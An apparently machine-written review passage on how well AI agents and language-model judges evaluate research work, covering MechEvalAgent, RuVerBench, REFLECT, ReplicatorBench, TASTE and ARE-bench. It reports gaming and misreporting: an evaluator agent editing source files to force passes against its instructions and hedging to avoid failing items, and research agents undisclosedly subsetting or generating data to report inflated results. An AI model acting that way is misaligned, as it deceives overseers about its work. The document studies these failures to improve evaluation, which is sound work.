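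The projects are all in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a particular task, and test it by switching components off or altering their activity. Tan (2025) argued in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field suits AI agents because its experiments run entirely on computers and test causes directly. Tan, who also worked on MechEvalAgent, added that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

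### Thirty projects and 23 checks

AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. For ten of these, the agent received a goal and a hypothesis from published work, such as finding the components that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to complete acronyms. For the other ten, it received an open-ended question with no established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were code repositories from human researchers' published work.

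MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code, receives each project's plan, code, data and report, along with a walkthrough of the code. It then fills in a checklist of up to 23 pass-or-fail items:

- **Coherence** (nine items) covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report justifies its choices and gives measures of uncertainty. Four of the items compare the work with the instructions the research agent received, so they don't apply to the human projects.
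- **Reproducibility** (11 items) covers whether the code runs, whether it does what the description says, and whether a second attempt gives the same results within 5%. The agent making the second attempt can't see the report, so it can't copy the numbers.
- **Generalizability** (three items) covers whether the finding holds for another model and for new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. The agent needs only one successful example for each and has three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

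Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times per project and passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. Human experts also reran the code and filled in the same checklist. They took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for projects by humans.

### Agreement with the experts

Of the two restricted evaluators, one saw the whole repository but could not run anything, and the other saw only the final report. The table shows how often each evaluator's verdicts agreed with the experts', in percent:

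| Evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code (MechEvalAgent) | 89.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Reads the repository | Not tested | 57.2 | 20.0 |
| Reads only the report | 84.7 | 26.4 | 24.4 |

Bai and colleagues report that agreement falls to about 45% on average without code access or execution. That figure matches the mean of the three report-only scores, while the two scores for the repository reader average 39%.

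Reading worked better for coherence than it did on average. The report-only evaluator came within five points of MechEvalAgent, and the gap can't be due to execution, because MechEvalAgent's coherence checks only read more of the project and don't run any code. Reading can catch errors like the one in a replication project whose report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, even though the circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance in the project's own test.

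Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that the experts' published explanations may be subjective or incomplete.

Access to the repository accounted for 31 points of the 54-point gap in reproducibility between the report-only evaluator and MechEvalAgent. This split is approximate because MechEvalAgent also graded four items that the other evaluators didn't, including whether the second attempt matched the original numbers.

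### The problems each side found

According to the headline figures, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had identified, or 77%, and 51 that they had not. Bai and colleagues also published averages per project, which convert to these counts:

| | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the experts | 41 | 42 | 3 | 86 |
| Of these, also found by MechEvalAgent | 35 | 33 | 1 | 69 |
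| Found only by MechEvalAgent | 12 | 52 | 4 | 68 |

The totals for the experts' problems are close to the headline figures, but the count of 68 additional problems is well above the headline count of 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On either count, most of the additional problems MechEvalAgent found concern reproducibility, which takes people the longest to check.

Some of these problems matter much less than others. Redundant code, for example, doesn't make a result wrong. MechEvalAgent marked code as redundant in 19 of the 30 projects, typically because an agent had copied a block instead of writing a reusable function. The experts disagreed with its redundancy judgment in 60 to 70% of projects, so redundancy alone could account for over a third of the 52 additional reproducibility problems.

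The same issue affects the claim that over 90% of projects had a reproducibility failure. A project counted as a failure if any of the three runs failed any of the 11 items, and the agents fixed many of their coding errors a few steps later. The results of the second attempt are more informative. Its numbers fell outside the 5% tolerance in 11 of the 30 projects, but it reached a different conclusion in only one.

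The study also double counts some disagreements. When MechEvalAgent fails an item that an expert passed, the study lowers the agent's agreement score but also counts the item as a problem that humans missed. Both can't be right, and to decide between them, someone would have to re-examine each disputed item without knowing who had reported it.

### A correlation that changed from 0.66 to 0.72

In the acronym project, the agent had to explain how GPT-2 turns a phrase like "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". It reported a circuit and a correlation of 0.66 on a test of how well the circuit worked. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The accepted range around the original value was 0.63 to 0.69, so the item failed in all three evaluation runs. The human expert had not reported a problem.

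The cause was a single line of code that calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples in the dataset. The agent did not report this, and MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used all the examples.

Rerunning the agent's script would probably not have exposed this, because the script would have used the same 20 examples and returned 0.66. The discrepancy appeared because MechEvalAgent redid the experiment from the instructions. A careful reader of the code could also have noticed the limit of 20, although the mismatched number gave a reason to look for it. Someone reading only the report could not have found the problem.

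The higher value doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, because small samples give imprecise correlations. If each example contributed one pair of values, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85. The report's fault was not disclosing the sample, so readers couldn't judge how precise the number was.

Undisclosed changes to the data can be much more misleading. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems an invented classification task and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so accuracy should not have gone much above 80% or 70%. One system reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

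### Too many failures without execution

One might expect a reviewer that can't run code to be too trusting. In this study, the restricted evaluators mostly erred the other way. These are the percentages of projects that failed some of the items:

| Item | Runs the code | Reads the repository | Reads only the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code follows the plan | 23.3 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| The code runs without error | 73.3 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
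| The code does the described computation correctly | 66.7 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| Someone could reconstruct the experiment | 0.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Results are stable across repeated runs | 0.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| The finding holds for another model | 10.0 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| The finding holds for new data | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

Most of the false fails are in the last four rows. An evaluator that hasn't tried a finding on another model has no evidence that the finding transfers, and these evaluators usually treated missing evidence as a failure. MechEvalAgent could look for an example of transfer and usually found one.

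But the report-only evaluator was lenient about the code. It passed every project on whether the code followed the plan, though it could see neither. It also never failed a project on correct computation, but this may reflect only a few projects, since many reports contain no code to grade. The repository reader failed about as many projects on correct computation as MechEvalAgent did. If both failed the same projects, this suggests that reading code can reveal many logical errors.

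The restricted evaluators' errors therefore depended heavily on what they did when they couldn't know the answer. This makes the agreement scores for generalizability hard to interpret. The experts recorded only three failures in that category, so an evaluator that passed every item without reading anything would have disagreed with them on three of the items they marked as pass or fail. Telling the repository reader to pass an item when in doubt might have raised its score from 20% to above MechEvalAgent's 81% without making it better at separating sound findings from unsound ones.

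*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found leniency instead. Its system checks a paper's claims one at a time and can mark a claim as unverified when the evidence is too thin. For comparison, a language model assessed the claims in a single pass from the paper and any code documentation, and it marked 29.6% of the problematic claims as supported. A paper is written to support its claims, so a quick reader will usually find something in their favour, but few papers include the extra tests that MechEvalAgent's generalizability items require.

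### Limits of the comparison

The experts were three of the study's authors, and only one of them graded each project. The study therefore didn't measure how often two experts would agree, so we can't tell whether 81% is close to the best any evaluator could achieve. The experts also gave MechEvalAgent's explanations an average of at least 4.7 out of 5 in each category. But they knew whose explanations they were rating, and it is easier to accept a detailed argument than to reach the same verdict independently.

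The checklist also favours the evaluator that can run code. Six of the ten items that the repository reader graded concern things that can only be settled by running the code, such as whether it executes or whether the results are stable. The experts had run the code before answering. A reader does poorly on these items almost by definition, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can tell a sound study from a flawed one. A fairer test would ask every evaluator the same question about the research, such as whether its main conclusion is correct, and compare the answers with a standard that none of them had helped to set.

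Execution also introduces errors. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, restrictions on file access and a system for tracking changes. They also found that the evaluator tended to avoid negative verdicts and used ambiguous wording to pass items. Failing an item if any one of three runs fails it counteracts this tendency but seems to overcorrect. When they required two failures out of three, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%, so some of the problems MechEvalAgent reported probably came from a single mistaken run.

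Two other studies separate the value of running code from the value of reading it. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws such as selective reporting in AI-generated research. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it read the code and the logs of the research process, without running the code, it was right 74% of the time.

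When Yue and colleagues switched off execution in FactReview on 28 papers with public code, its judgments became slightly less accurate. The share of problematic claims that it wrongly supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, and the share of sound claims that it supported fell from 80.0% to 76.8%. Removing a check based only on reading the experimental design had a larger effect. Across the full set of 300 papers, the share of problematic claims wrongly supported rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. Execution had a small effect partly because it seldom worked. Even after repairs, only eight of the 28 papers yielded a run that could serve as evidence for any of their claims.

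## RuVerBench and TASTE: how accurately language models judge written work

In nearly every benchmark discussed so far, a language model reads at least part of the agent's work, even when a program also runs the code. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often language models judge such work correctly. In RuVerBench, the model decides whether a piece of work meets one concrete criterion. In TASTE, it picks the better of two research proposals, and no written criterion determines which is better.

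### One output, one criterion, one label

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items. Each item contains an AI agent's output, one written criterion, and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The language model being tested answers yes or no, and its score depends on how well its answers match the human verdicts.

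The output is a research report in 1,615 of the items and a coding trajectory in the other 843. A coding trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results during a software task. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the trajectories average 49,400. For example, one criterion for a report requires all its information to fall between 2019 and 2023, and one for a trajectory requires the agent to read a file before editing it.

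The criteria come from four existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. For example, nobody can check that a report uses "the most up-to-date information" unless the task specifies a date. They also removed criteria that depended on personal preference or combined several independent conditions. The results therefore apply to well-written criteria, and a judge would probably do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

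Two groups of people, hired annotators and an internal team, labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each group had handed out its verdicts at random in the same proportions. About 54% of the items meet their criterion, so *p*ₑ is roughly 0.50 and κ comes to 0.808. The groups thus covered about four-fifths of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers then rechecked the 235 or so disputed items and settled each one. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item, and would cost around $24,500 at American rates for skilled annotators.

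### Judges compared with people

The plain percentage of correct verdicts would be misleading here, because 698 of the 843 coding items meet their criterion. A judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Suppose that 80 of 100 items meet their criterion:

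| Judge | Correct passes, out of 80 | Correct fails, out of 20 | Verdicts correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Reads the work | 72 | 16 | 88% | 85% |

The researchers calculate this score separately for four types of criterion in each half of the benchmark and average the four. These are the results for the best of the 18 models they tested in spring 2026, and for the two groups of people, measured against the final labels:

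| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Hired annotators | 95.40 | 94.76 |
| Internal team | 93.58 | 86.24 |
| Average of the two groups | 94.49 | 90.50 |

On research reports, the best model judge is as accurate as the human judges. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 comes within about a point of the human average, but whether it has reached human accuracy depends on the comparison group. It was more accurate than the internal team and clearly less accurate than the hired annotators, and the two groups differ by 8.5 points.

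The human scores are also slightly inflated. When the two groups agreed, their verdict became the final label without further review, so neither group could be marked wrong on that item. If both had made the same mistake, a model judge that got the item right would have been marked wrong.

### The errors judges make

On research reports, most judges handled criteria about format and numbers better than those about logic and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. On coding trajectories, judges were weaker on tool use and compliance with project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 overall but only 72.1 on tool use. However, the tool-use category has only about 92 items. If failures are as common there as in the other coding items, about 16 of them fail their criterion, and misjudging one of those would change a judge's tool-use score by about three points.

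Peng and colleagues read the incorrect verdicts and found two common patterns. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title and the statistical test it used, among other things, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion. In the other, the judge adds its own requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources because the answer didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

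A model can be strict when judging one kind of work and lenient when judging another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required when it judged trajectories, but accepted near-matches in research reports. An error rate measured on one benchmark may therefore not apply to another.

Changing the judge's instructions does not reliably fix its errors. Telling judges to pass an item only when the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding trajectories by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, with about 170 coding items, so part of each change may be noise.

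### Batching and voting

Judging one criterion at a time uses many tokens because the judge has to process the whole output again for each verdict. The coding items cover 210 tasks, with about four criteria each. Checking four criteria separately on an average trajectory takes nearly 200,000 tokens, while checking them all in one request, known as batching, takes about 50,000.

On research reports, the effect of batching ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5, with no clear trend. On coding trajectories, the losses were severe. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per request and 35.4 with five. It had scored about 81 on the full set with one criterion per request, so a loss of 35.4 points would leave it no better than chance. Some of the loss may have come from malformed answers, which the researchers replaced with random verdicts, and the sample was again small. Still, every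 model tested lost accuracy on trajectories once a request contained four or five criteria.

Voting spends more money to gain accuracy. The same model judges an item several times, and the majority verdict counts. If each verdict is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

Taking the majority of three votes makes a judge more accurate only on items it gets right more than half the time. Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on an item the judge usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one it usually gets wrong.

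Peng and colleagues saw both effects. On coding trajectories, five votes improved Kimi K2.6's score by 3.0 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4.3, and further votes added almost nothing. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. That model had been wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. A single vote on those was still correct 10.5% of the time, but a majority of nine never was. (The zero is true by definition, since the researchers had sorted the criteria by the same nine votes.)

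A panel of different models might do better than one model voting repeatedly, because the models make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues conclude that these judges are not interchangeable. But the overlap is larger than independent mistakes would produce. If overlap means the share of items both judges got wrong, out of all items either got wrong, two independent judges that each err 8% of the time would overlap by only about 4%. A panel would therefore catch many errors, but fewer than it would if the judges' mistakes were independent.

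### From one verdict to a whole task

A judge that looks accurate on single criteria can still be unreliable on whole tasks. Suppose a task has 15 criteria and the judge gets 89% of its verdicts right. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 15 verdicts are right is

0.89¹⁵ ≈ 0.17.

So about five tasks in six would contain at least one wrong verdict. (A balanced accuracy of 89.4 doesn't translate exactly into 89% of verdicts. With RuVerBench's mix of coding items, it is compatible with anything from about 82% to 96%.)

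Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a trajectory that is long or confusing makes every criterion harder to check. This concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. The average is 89% in each of these cases:

| How the errors fall | Tasks with all 15 verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 17% |
| Half the tasks are easy (99% of verdicts right) and half are hard (79%) | 44% |
| Every error falls in the same 11% of tasks | 89% |

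When a judge's errors are correlated within a task, it gets every verdict right on more tasks but makes many more errors on the rest. In the last row, it gets all 15 verdicts wrong on one task in nine. Random mistakes on different criteria partly cancel when a benchmark averages them, but misjudging a whole task can cause good work to be scored as a failure.

How a benchmark combines the verdicts matters as much. Suppose a judge has 89% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent. Work that truly meets 60% of its criteria will score about 58% on average, so the judge's errors barely change the average score under a rubric that averages its criteria, as PaperBench's does. If work must instead be judged to meet every criterion to pass, work that truly meets all 15 passes only 17% of the time. Work that misses exactly one passes about 2% of the time, because the judge has to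 be wrong about that criterion and right about the other 14. Long lists of compulsory criteria therefore produce few false passes but many false fails.

### Flaws that no criterion names

RuVerBench specifies what the judge should look for, but a reviewer of research often has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by planting faults in research agents' work. A language model edited one step in the record of an agent's work, or one passage in its final report, to introduce a single fault, and left everything else unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version contained the fault and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs of original and edited versions, with 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

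The judge scored the two versions separately on general qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the best success rate for reasoning, at 45.7%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had the best rates for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

Because a tie counts as a miss, these rates don't imply that the judges were guessing. A judge that gave everything the same score would get 0%, as Qwen3-32B did on reasoning faults. A single flaw in a long report may also deserve only a small deduction, which a coarse scale can't express. The experiment therefore shows that judges are insensitive to individual flaws, but not that they would confuse good research with bad.

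Detection rates also varied by the kind of fault. GPT-5.4 detected 90.9% of structural faults in tool use but only 37.0% of faults in groundedness, which is roughly whether the agent's steps rest on the evidence it found. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 11 structural faults, so the 90.9% figure is imprecise. The low rate for groundedness is more worrying because groundedness is central to whether a research report can be trusted.

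The judges were more accurate when they scored the work in smaller pieces. When they scored single steps of the agent's record, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Success rates on reports rose by similar amounts when the judges scored them passage by passage. But some faults are visible only in context. Each paragraph of a report that drifts off topic can make sense on its own, and judges caught this fault more often when they read the whole report.

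General quality ratings are also a poor way to choose among several attempts. Wang, He and colleagues had judges pick the original from a set that included four to seven flawed versions. The judges were less accurate than they were on single pairs, and the drop was largest for the long records of agents' steps.

### The same work under two judges

A written standard can also be a whole document, such as a plan that a human team wrote for the same study. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had retested on new data. Twenty claims replicated by the teams' criteria and 19 did not. An AI agent extracts the details of the original study, plans a replication, runs it and interprets the result. GPT-4o grades the agent's documents against the human teams', except in the execution stage, where it inspects the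 logs and outputs.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5 as the judge. These are the two judges' scores, out of 100, for the same work by an agent running on o3:

| Stage | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of the study | 61 | 60 |
| Planning the replication | 84 | 54 |
| Running it | 95 | 88 |
| Interpreting the result | 95 | 72 |

The judges nearly agreed on extraction, where each detail has a short reference answer, and were fairly close on execution, where they could consult logs. They differed by 30 points on the plan. The choice of judge also changed the ranking. For interpretation, o3 came first of four models when GPT-4o judged and third when GPT-5 did.

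On a sample of 128 checkpoints from the last three stages, the correlation between the two judges was only 0.403. GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.659 with those of human graders, and GPT-5's had 0.525. The human graders didn't agree closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders, was 0.591. The disagreement therefore comes partly from the standard itself, since two sound plans for the same study can differ in many details. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may agree more, but they would still have to apply a vague standard.

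The benchmark also checks, without a judge, whether the agent reached the same conclusion as the human team. GPT-4o gave GPT-5-mini's interpretations 87 points, but GPT-5-mini's conclusion was right for only 19 of the 39 claims, about what a coin toss would achieve. The interpretation score averages 13 items, most of them about summarizing and comparing results, so an agent can score well and still get the main question wrong.

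### Choosing between research proposals

Some research decisions have no reference document. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one of them, the choice between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

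Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs in which the two scores differed by at least two points. It contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

The correct answer for each pair is one confident researcher's preference. To estimate human performance, the team compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion, and found 77% agreement. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing. Fable 5 was at the upper edge of that range, and every other model was inside it.

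Even a perfect judge of proposals couldn't reach 100% on this benchmark, because the labels contain errors. If each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it independently with probability *r*, they agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². Agreement of 77% implies that *r* is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the labels about 87% of the time. The benchmark also uses only clear-cut pairs. On ordinary pairs, the experts barely agreed, so a model would have little to predict.

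Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to specific biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but didn't consistently help the other models.

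The recorded discussions show why no rubric would easily settle these choices. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Doing the research could resolve those, but proposals are judged to decide whether to do the research.

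Models that score low on TASTE may still have other kinds of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgment through experiments. A model receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments one after another and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate agent writes all the code. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human attempt. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

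The two findings are compatible. In TasteVal, the problem is already chosen, and the model learns from each experiment whether its last idea worked. In TASTE, the model has to predict without feedback which project a particular group of researchers would prefer. TasteVal has only eight tasks, but its grading uses a measured score rather than anyone's preferences.

### Which written standards a model can check

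In the data augmentation task, a current model is about as reliable as a trained person at judging whether the agent's report gives both accuracy figures and states a drop of about 3 points. Both criteria name something the report either contains or omits. The judgment covers only what the report says, not whether the agent trained a model.

A judge model can also check, somewhat less reliably, whether the agent's record shows equal training times for both models. The evidence is scattered through a long trajectory, so the judge should assess this criterion in a separate request, perhaps with three to five votes. The benchmark builder also has to think of the criterion in advance. If the rubric only calls for "a sound experiment", the results from REFLECT suggest that the judge will often score work with unequal training times as highly as work without that flaw.

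Splitting a broad standard into specific criteria therefore lets a model check more, but only for things the builder foresaw. It does little to help a model judge whether augmentation was worth studying. Experts also disagree about such questions, so benchmark builders who rely on expert answers should report how often the experts agree before scoring any model against them.

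## ARE-bench: validating tasks that have only a written standard

A judge that applies every criterion accurately still gives wrong verdicts if the criteria are wrong. When the ground truth is text-only, benchmark builders can't find these mistakes by running a reference program, so they need other tests. ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, is a useful case because its checklists cover work from literature searches to replies to reviewers, and its builders tested them with deliberately bad submissions.

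### Requests from the middle of real projects

Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who worked with AI agents and collected their session records and project files. Each of the 75 tasks starts with a real request made partway through a project, such as repairing a failed script or restructuring a paper. The agent gets the request but not the checklist. It also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply (about ten on average) and the project folder as it stood then, including outdated drafts and failed attempts.

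The checklists have 1,173 yes-or-no items, about 16 per task, divided among seven stages of research. One task can involve several stages. The last column gives the percentage of tasks on which an agent passed every item in the stage, averaged over seven models:

| Stage | Example of the work | Tasks | Items | Passed every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Verifying what a cited source says | 26 | 111 | 77.7 |
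| Design | Choosing control conditions | 41 | 268 | 59.5 |
| Data and environment | Resolving software conflicts | 20 | 45 | 86.4 |
| Code | Writing unit tests | 32 | 217 | 71.3 |
| Execution | Resuming an interrupted run | 33 | 173 | 57.4 |
| Analysis | Reporting negative results | 34 | 92 | 71.2 |
| Writing | Responding to reviewers | 31 | 267 | 61.9 |

The percentages depend partly on the length of the lists. Agents did equally well on code and analysis, but a task has about seven code items and fewer than three analysis items, so an analysis item is probably harder to pass than a code item.

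Survey, design and writing make up 55% of the items, and a script could check few of those. Even when the agent has run an experiment, the judge, GLM-5.3, reads the submitted files and logs without rerunning the code.

The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed every item on 66.2% of tasks, averaged over three attempts at each. It passed 92.7% of individual items, and 47 of its 76 failed attempts missed only one or two. Because an attempt must pass every item to succeed, a single faulty item can turn a success into a failure. If faulty items caused all 47 of those failures, which is unlikely, the score should have been 87%.

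The score also depends on which requirements the builders write down. Lin and colleagues kept the agents' work and the judge's verdicts fixed and recalculated three models' scores using different sets of checklist items. The narrowest set covers the requested deliverables and general professional norms. A wider set adds requirements from earlier decisions and from the project's papers, code and data. The full checklist also includes needs that emerged only when the researcher later asked for changes, if a competent researcher could have inferred them at the time.

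| Model | Deliverables and norms | With requirements from earlier work | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

Some drop was likely because a conjunctive score requires every item to pass, and adding items makes that harder. Lin and colleagues don't report how many items each set contains. But DeepSeek and Kimi, which were level on the narrow set, finished 11.6 points apart on the full checklist, so the added requirements seem to measure something the narrow set misses.

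### Two repairs of the same training run

In one task, a researcher was rebuilding CylindFormer, a method that locates a camera by matching its photograph to a three-dimensional scan. The official code repository contained only a README, so the researcher had an agent write the code from the paper. Training had started, but each step took about 28 seconds, and one of the losses (the error measures that training is meant to reduce) stayed at zero. The researcher asked the agent to fix and resume the training while keeping the method consistent with the paper.

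Lin and colleagues compare two attempts. In both, training resumed with nonzero losses, and the model's parameters changed as they should. One attempt passed all 20 items on the checklist. The other passed 16, because it had changed the method in four places:

| Part of the method | What the paper specifies | What the agent's code did |
|---|---|---|
| Combining features from the photograph and the scan | Coordinates that agree with the grid of features | Pushed some samples to the edge of the grid |
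| Labelling patches as matching | Overlap above 30% in both the image and the 3D scan; below 20% in both is a non-match, and anything between is ignored | Used a single overlap ratio |
| Loss for coarse matching | Distance between features, weighted by overlap | Used squared distance and different weights |
| Loss for fine matching | A related loss, also based on distance | Reused the altered distance and weights |

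The squared distance is easy to overlook. The loss has a margin of 0.1 for matching pairs, which sets how close their features should be. The agent kept that number but compared it with *d*² instead of *d*. The margin therefore corresponded to a distance of

√0.1 ≈ 0.32,

about three times as loose as the paper intends. No error message would reveal this. The same change also accounts for much of the failure on the fine-matching loss, so the four failed items represent fewer than four separate mistakes.

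A check that only ran the code would have passed both repairs, because both programs trained and produced a usable checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). It would probably also have passed another attempt, by an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That agent kept the name of a component that combines information from neighbouring points, but its code processed each point separately.

A more specific test could have caught the squared distance by giving the loss function two features a known distance apart. But agents could organise their files as they liked, so there was no set function for a fixed test to call. For the same reason, some SWE-bench tests rejected working solutions that used different function names. A written checklist item avoids this problem, and the CylindFormer checklist explicitly accepts equivalent formulas.

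The checklist shows that one repair departed from the paper, but not that it works worse, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare the final accuracy of the models trained in the two attempts. For a researcher trying to test the published method, the departure is a failure either way.

### Testing the checklist with bad submissions

Some benchmarks of everyday research work have reference programs. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 tasks based on a research intern's work, each with a reference solution and a test script. Lin and colleagues couldn't assume they had a correct solution, because researchers had often later found fault with the original agent's work.

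They used that work for a narrower purpose, to test whether the judge invents evidence. The judge grades the work, and the builders confirm that it contains the evidence cited for each verdict. This check doesn't detect a judge that quotes a real line of code but misunderstands it.

The judge then grades an empty submission, which should score close to zero. A higher score means that an agent can pass some items by doing nothing. In the CylindFormer task, "the raw data are unchanged" would be such an item. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench's airline tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people delegate to AI assistants, reports that an agent that sent one fixed reply and used no tools passed none of 397 validation tasks. With a conjunctive score, however, an agent that does nothing can pass some items and still score zero, because failing any one item fails the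 task. Builders therefore need to check each item separately.

A fabricated submission looks complete but has false content. For CylindFormer, it might contain a made-up training log and a report of excellent accuracy. It should score clearly below real attempts; otherwise, the judge is rewarding appearances. Lin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "clearly" and don't report how the test submissions scored. The test is also easier than much of the real grading, since an invented log may contradict the other files, while the squared distance is in code that an agent honestly wrote and ran.

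Finally, an agent attempts the task, and the task's author reviews every item it failed. The task goes to peer review only if each failure is a real mistake on a valid item. Otherwise, the author revises the instructions or the checklist and runs the task again. This step detects false fails, such as when an item requires something the agent had no way to know. It is less likely to catch false passes, because the author has to review only the failures. If the agent passes every item, the builders check whether the checklist is complete and strict enough, but if it fails some items, a false pass on another can go unnoticed.

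These steps don't measure how often the judge is right. Lin and colleagues compared two other judges, from DeepSeek and Qwen, on 9,874 verdicts and found that they agreed on 92.8%. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. That is about one item in 15, or roughly one per task, so the choice of judge could considerably change the percentage of fully passed tasks. The models' ranking by individual items passed changed little. Lin and colleagues name independent human grading as the next step.

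### When the written standard is wrong

If the person who wrote the CylindFormer checklist had copied the margin as 0.01 instead of 0.1, the judge would still cite real lines of code, the empty submission would still score near zero, and the fabricated one would still score badly. But a correct repair would fail the item, and the checklist's author might well confirm that failure on review unless they checked the paper. Checking wouldn't help if the misprint were in the paper itself. A missing item can also go unnoticed in every test, because submissions are graded only on the items in the checklist.

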